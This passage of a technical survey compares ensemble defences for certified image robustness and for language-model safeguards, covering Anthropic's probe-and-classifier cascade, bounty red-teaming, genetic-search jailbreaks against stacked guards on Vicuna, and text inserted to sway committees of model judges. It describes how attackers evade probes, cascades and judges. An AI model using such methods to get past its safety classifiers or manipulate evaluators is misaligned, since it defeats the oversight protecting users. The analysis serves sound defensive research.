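The attack found false certificates in all 15 tested settings, for 2.7% to 88.9% of the pictures that the cascade had certified and labelled correctly.

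They also write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member. Their results show this in only seven settings, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy under attack was always higher than its best member's certified accuracy, so those tests do not show that cascading made the system less robust, though a stronger attack might. Most of the tests used a faster substitute for the real certifier during the attack. Using the real one on an MNIST cascade lowered its accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93% but took about 70 times as long.

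### A weighted vote with a sound certificate

Mangal and colleagues offer a weighted vote instead. The system returns the label with the most weight, whether or not the members behind it are certified. For the certificate, let c(k) be the total weight of the members that certify label k, and u the total weight of the members that certify nothing. The system certifies label y if

c(y) > u + c(j) for every other label j

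The members that certify y choose it on every allowed picture. The uncertified members may all switch to j, but no certified member can change its label. Label j therefore receives at most u + c(j), which is less than the weight that y is certain to keep.

In the cascade example, two members with a weight of ½ each give c(cat) = ½ and u = ½ on the original photograph, so the system correctly issues no certificate. A robust majority always meets the condition, and a smaller group can meet it if the other certified members disagree with one another. If three members certify cat, two certify dog and two certify frog, cat wins with fewer than half of the votes on every allowed picture.

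Such a vote can in principle certify more pictures than any single member does. Mangal and colleagues describe three members that each certify the correct label on 50 of 100 pictures, arranged so that two members certify each of the first 75. The vote then certifies all 75, which is the most that the earlier counting limit allows.

Their experiments fell far short of this. Across 23 settings, neither equal nor learned weights certified more pictures than the best single member. For the large CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, an equal vote had a certified accuracy of 18.07%, compared with 52.65% for the best member. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on the pictures that earlier ones could not certify, so the members' certificates rarely covered the same picture. The learned weights usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one member, which effectively reduced the ensemble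 to a single network.

Training three networks separately on all of the data caused the opposite problem. Their certificates covered nearly the same pictures, so voting could add little. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the equal vote certified 43.48% and the learned one 42.35%, both below the best member's 46.43%. Voting can help only if the members' certificates overlap in pairs but not completely, and Mangal and colleagues leave designing such training to future work.

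### Members that see separate pixels

A vote can also carry a certificate without any certified members, if each change to the input can affect only one member. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) achieves this with feature partition aggregation, which divides the pixels among T networks. Each network trains and classifies using only its own pixels. In an ℓ₀ attack, the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount.

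Suppose the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b. Changing r pixels affects at most r members. In the worst case, each of them switches from the leader to the runner-up, so the leader loses r votes and the runner-up gains r. The leader stays ahead if

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2

If the leader also wins ties, the guarantee is (a − b)/2 pixels, rounded down. A lead of 60 votes to 30 withstands any change to 15 pixels, or to 14 if the leader loses ties. The same argument covers changes to the training data, because altering one pixel position in every training picture still affects only one member. But the guarantee gives no protection under the usual ℓ∞ budget, where the attacker can slightly change every pixel and so affect every member.

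Plurality voting wastes the votes for all but the top two labels. Run-off voting uses them in a second round, in which every member chooses between the top two labels by comparing their logits. Suppose four members vote cat, cat, dog and frog, and ties favour cat. One altered pixel can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and give dog a plurality, so plurality voting cannot guarantee the prediction against even one altered pixel. Suppose also that the members voting for dog and frog both have cat as their second choice. In a run-off between cat and dog, cat wins by three votes to one, and a single altered pixel can at most produce a tie, which cat wins.

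An attacker can defeat the run-off in two ways, and the guarantee is set by the easier one:

- Make another label beat the winner in the second round. If that label was not already in the top two, the attacker must also get it there.
- Push the winner out of the top two in the first round. This requires two other labels to overtake it. Moving one vote from the winner to a rival reduces the winner's lead over that rival by two and over the other rival by one.

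Hammoudeh and Lowd compare the rules by the median number of pixels an attacker can change without altering the answer, counting every misclassified picture as a failure. On CIFAR-10, the median was 11 of 1,024 pixels with plurality voting and 13 with a run-off. On MNIST, it was 9 of 784 with plurality and 12 with a run-off. Randomised ablation, which repeatedly classifies a picture with most of its pixels hidden, reached 10 on both. In a separate comparison using the same 180 CIFAR-10 networks for both votes, switching from plurality to the run-off raised the share of pictures certified against changes to any 24 pixels from 38.53% to 41.60%, with no new training.

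Dividing the pixels among networks lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 system with a median of 13 pixels used 115 networks, each of which saw about nine pixels, and together they labelled 62.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. The system with a median of 10 pixels labelled 75.0% correctly. Spacing each network's pixels regularly across the picture, instead of choosing them at random, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points.

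### Smoothing the whole combination

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If an attacker moves the picture by an ℓ₂ distance r, the noisy copies before and after the change still overlap, so the probability cannot fall below

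Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The answer stays the most common one as long as this is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 for p = 0.8 and 0.64 for p = 0.9. In practice, the system estimates a lower limit for p from thousands of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. The system abstains unless this limit is above one half.

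The formula only requires the classifier to give an answer for each noisy copy. A designer can therefore combine the members first, by averaging, voting or a gate, and then smooth the result. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls this ensemble-before-smoothing and applies it to averaging and to a rule that picks the member with the largest margin. The certificate covers the choice of member because every noisy copy passes through the whole system.

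Averaging helps by making the answers on noisy copies more consistent. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, split the variation in a network's logits into a part caused by random training and a part caused by the noise. Averaging k similar networks multiplies each part's variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between networks for that part. They estimated ζ at about 0 for training and 0.82 for noise, so ten networks remove 90% of the first variance but only 16% of the second. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had average certified radii 5% to 21% larger than their strongest member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

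Yang and colleagues also found a modest gain from plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.5, one network had a certified accuracy of 21.9% and an average of three had 24.2%. Their diversity-regularised training raised this to 30.3%. To motivate it, they derived conditions for a weighted average to be robust within radius r. For each wrong class, let m be the average margin of the correct class over it, g the length of the averaged gradient of that margin, and β a limit on how quickly the gradients can change. With weights that sum to 1, the average is robust if

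g ≤ m/r − βr for every wrong class

and cannot be robust if g exceeds m/r + βr for any of them. The training therefore rewards large margins and gradients that cancel out.

The theorem is too loose to explain the result at a radius of 1.5. For networks whose probabilities are averaged over the noise, β is 2/σ² and m cannot exceed 1, so the first condition can hold only up to a radius of about 0.71σ. The reported accuracies instead come from the smoothing certificate, which uses no gradients, so gradients that cancel cannot inflate them as they can inflate accuracy under PGD.

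An ensemble may not need several separate networks. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) attaches five output heads to one network and reports that, in some settings, this beat ensembles of up to ten separate networks. The paper also says that diversity-regularised training takes a lot of computation, although Yang and colleagues call it lightweight.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks on labels softened by a teacher network, optionally with a different noise level for each network. It combines the networks using either an average weighted by their certified accuracy or a geometric median, which is the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the networks' own. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

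| System | σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | σ = 1, radius 1 | σ = 1, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 37% | 11% | 6% |
| Earlier weighted ensemble | 46% | 16% | 9% |
| Same noise level, weighted average | 47% | 15% | 8% |
| Same noise level, geometric median | 51% | 16% | 11% |
| Different noise levels, weighted average | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Different noise levels, geometric median | 45% | 18% | 12% |

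Sadig and colleagues conclude that the median suits small radii and the weighted average large ones. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the better choice depends more on how the members were trained. At every radius they list, the median did at least as well as the weighted average when the members were trained with the same noise level, and no better when the noise levels differed.

The new ensembles clearly beat the baselines in the same study, but their best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 is 15%, below the 21.9% that Yang and colleagues reported for a single network five years earlier. How well the networks are trained evidently affects certified accuracy at least as much as the combination rule does.

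## Do the same lessons hold for language-model safeguards?

Certificates depend on a defined perturbation set, and attacks on language models aren't confined to one. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the developer wants the model to refuse, and the attacker may reword the whole request. Maloyan proves a limit on how often attacks succeed, but only for changes within a small distance of the original text, and notes that jailbreaks fall outside that distance.

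The attacker's main constraint is that a heavily disguised request can make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks that split up a request and obscured the answer. On difficult science questions, the attacks lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, usually as graded by another language model. A stronger attack may raise this rate, just as it may lower measured robust accuracy.

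A safeguard either allows or refuses a request. The simplest combination rule is a veto, which refuses a request if any safeguard flags it. A veto stops an attack whenever at least one member catches it, so it reaches the selection ceiling on harmful requests without having to identify which member is correct. But it also adds up the members' mistakes on harmless requests, so seven safeguards that each refuse a different 1% of these requests together refuse 7%. A fair comparison of combinations therefore requires the same rate of false refusals for each.

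### Weighting a probe and a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic combine scores instead of using a veto. Their classifiers score the user's prompt and the model's answer so far, taken together, for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

An external classifier is a separate language model trained for this task. A linear probe reuses the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small external classifier.

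The combined score is

z = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_classifier

and the system refuses if z is above a threshold. The table compares this rule with a veto, using invented logits, α = ½ and a threshold of 0.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Veto | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, missed by the classifier | 3 | −1 | refuse | 1.0, refuse |
| Harmless, false alarm by the classifier | −4 | 1 | refuse | −1.5, allow |
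| Harmful, disguised from the probe | −8 | 3 | refuse | −2.5, allow |

The weighted score corrects the false alarm, but one extreme logit can still decide the result, as it can when image classifiers average their logits.

The offline test used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. An attack succeeded if a grading model judged the answer harmful and the safeguard never flagged it. A late flag still counted as a successful defence, so the true attack success rate may be higher. The researchers set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so no combination could look better simply by refusing more.

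The best probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Averaging it with an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave the lowest rate of any combination and clearly beat both members. Pairing that classifier with another external classifier about a third of its size helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weighting α for each pair on the test exchanges, which favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

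### The argument from rank correlation

To explain the larger gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared how similarly the members ranked the red-teaming exchanges. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two classifiers put the exchanges in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers.

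Averaging two classifiers can help when their errors differ, because a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. If both give low scores to the same harmful exchanges, the average is low too. By the variance formula given earlier for averaged networks, averaging two similar members removes only 5% of the variance in their errors if the correlation between those errors is 0.9, but 25% if it is 0.5. The probe reads the protected model's activations while the external classifiers read text, so their errors could plausibly differ even though all of them were trained on similar data.

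However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of correlation. The probe was more accurate than the smaller external classifier, so it might have been the better partner even with the same correlation. The researchers also correlated the classifiers' scores, not their errors. Two accurate classifiers will rank many exchanges alike because both are right, and a noisy classifier will correlate less with any partner without adding useful information.

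### The cascade that Anthropic deployed

The production system saves computation by running the external classifier only when the probe gives a reason to:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and the external classifier never runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the external classifier scores the exchange too, and the system uses 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier to decide whether to refuse.

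Passing the first threshold does not cause a refusal, so the designers can set it low. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a single external classifier on every exchange. Running the classifier on only 5.5% of exchanges cuts computation about eighteenfold, and using a classifier that needs less computation probably accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

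Attackers can also exploit the cascade by changing which member makes the decision, as they could with the certified cascades whose guarantees failed. An exchange that gets a low enough score from the probe never reaches the classifier.

Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to attack its systems through an ordinary API. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

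| System | Computation, relative to the first | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then weighted score | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

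The last system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, and in an estimated 1,736 hours nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But that rate is based on a single discovery. If the last system were as vulnerable as the first, and discoveries were independent, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, the chance would be about 48%. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, questions and protected models. Experts outside the reward programme did find attacks on the two-classifier cascade that worked on all the questions, using considerable effort and automated tools.

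The offline test is the better evidence that weighting the two scores helps, because it compared the combination with each score alone on the same exchanges and at the same refusal rate. But its attacks were fixed in advance, whereas the red-teamers could adapt to the deployed system, so their results are better evidence about the system as a whole. Those results do not show how much of the protection comes from the weighting, because the red-teamers never attacked a version without it.

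### An independent attack on stacked safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared combined safeguards with their members under adaptive attack. They did not test Anthropic's system. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and combined them by veto:

- a filter for improbable text and another for unusual tokens
- a guard model, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers
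- two linear probes, each reading one layer of Vicuna
- an added instruction that encourages refusal
- a method that answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote

The attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines prompts and keeps the most promising ones. It targeted each member, four of the pairs, and the full stack with and without the guard model. The prediction in the table is the share of requests on which every member failed when attacked separately. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time.

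| System | Attack success | Prediction from separate attacks | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| The two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Unusual-token filter and altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

No pair of safeguards did better than the stronger of the two alone. Combining six safeguards helped, but less than expected from attacks on each one separately. The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection.

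Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the members, but chance in the attack's search may explain much of it. When the attack was run twice on the unprotected model, the correlation between the two runs' successes was only 0.62. With a success rate of 74%, both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests, which is the same as the prediction for the two probes. A prediction that counts only the requests on which several separate searches all succeed is therefore too low, even if the safeguards do nothing.

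The correlation with no safeguard, 0.62, is a useful baseline for judging diversity. It is this high because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The highest correlation between any two safeguards was 0.646, barely above the baseline. Differences between requests affect Anthropic's comparison less, because both of its pairs scored the same exchanges.

The interactions are much clearer in the false refusals, which involve no search. On 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, Vicuna refused 8 without safeguards. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 requests were each refused by at least one safeguard, but the full stack refused 83. The added instruction and the altered copies both change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer borderline requests, but a designer still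 cannot work out the stack's refusal rate from tests of the individual safeguards.

The tests also show how an attacker can defeat a probe. The probe on Vicuna's middle layer blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts that the search had optimised against it. Anthropic's cascade also relies on a probe, to decide when the classifier runs. That probe may be harder to defeat because it reads every layer and monitors the answer as well as the prompt. Red-teamers also couldn't compute its score, as the search did for every candidate prompt with Vicuna's probe.

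The guard model's strength also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attacks from the genetic search but 19% when another language model rewrote the requests, even though the second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a similar weakness in ten guard models, all of which were less accurate on new prompts than on those from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the benchmark prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

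Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. Combined, the six safeguards other than the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, slightly more than the 5.3% that the best of the six let through alone. All seven together stopped all 300 attempts, but they also refused all 100 harmless requests, half of which Llama-2 refused even without any safeguards.

### Committees of model judges

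A model judge is a language model that scores other models' answers, and an attacker can insert text into an answer to change its score. Maloyan tested whether a majority vote among judges from different model families prevents this. His attack used up to 1,000 queries to search for effective text. It counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the judge's choice between two answers.

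| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| One judge, Gemma-3-4B | 73.8% |
| Three kinds of filter together | 42.1% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

The margins of error are 5.5 to 6.8 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement from one judge to seven. Committees of judges from a single model family helped much less in preliminary tests.

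Maloyan's robust-majority theorem does not explain these results, because it covers only small changes to the input and inserted instructions can be far larger. He also cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which does not limit the size of the change but needs independent judges that are each right more than half the time. Maloyan counts a judge as right whenever the attack fails, and estimates an accuracy of 57% for Claude 3 Opus and 54% for GPT-4, but 42% for Llama-3.2-3B and 26% for Gemma-3-4B. He accepts that Condorcet's theorem does not cover his committees.

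Even if the judges erred independently, that would not explain an attack success rate as low as the measured 19.3%. Seven independent judges, each as accurate as Claude 3 Opus, would reach the right majority verdict 65% of the time, so attacks would still succeed 35% of the time, even though Claude 3 Opus was the hardest to fool of the five judges tested individually.

Maloyan suggests that an attack tailored to one judge transfers only partly to the others. Between open models, the transfer rate was 50.5% to 62.6%. If so, the committee results measure resistance to transferred attacks, which varied image ensembles also handled well. An attacker could instead use the 1,000 queries to target the committee's verdict directly, keeping only the texts that fool four of the seven judges at once.
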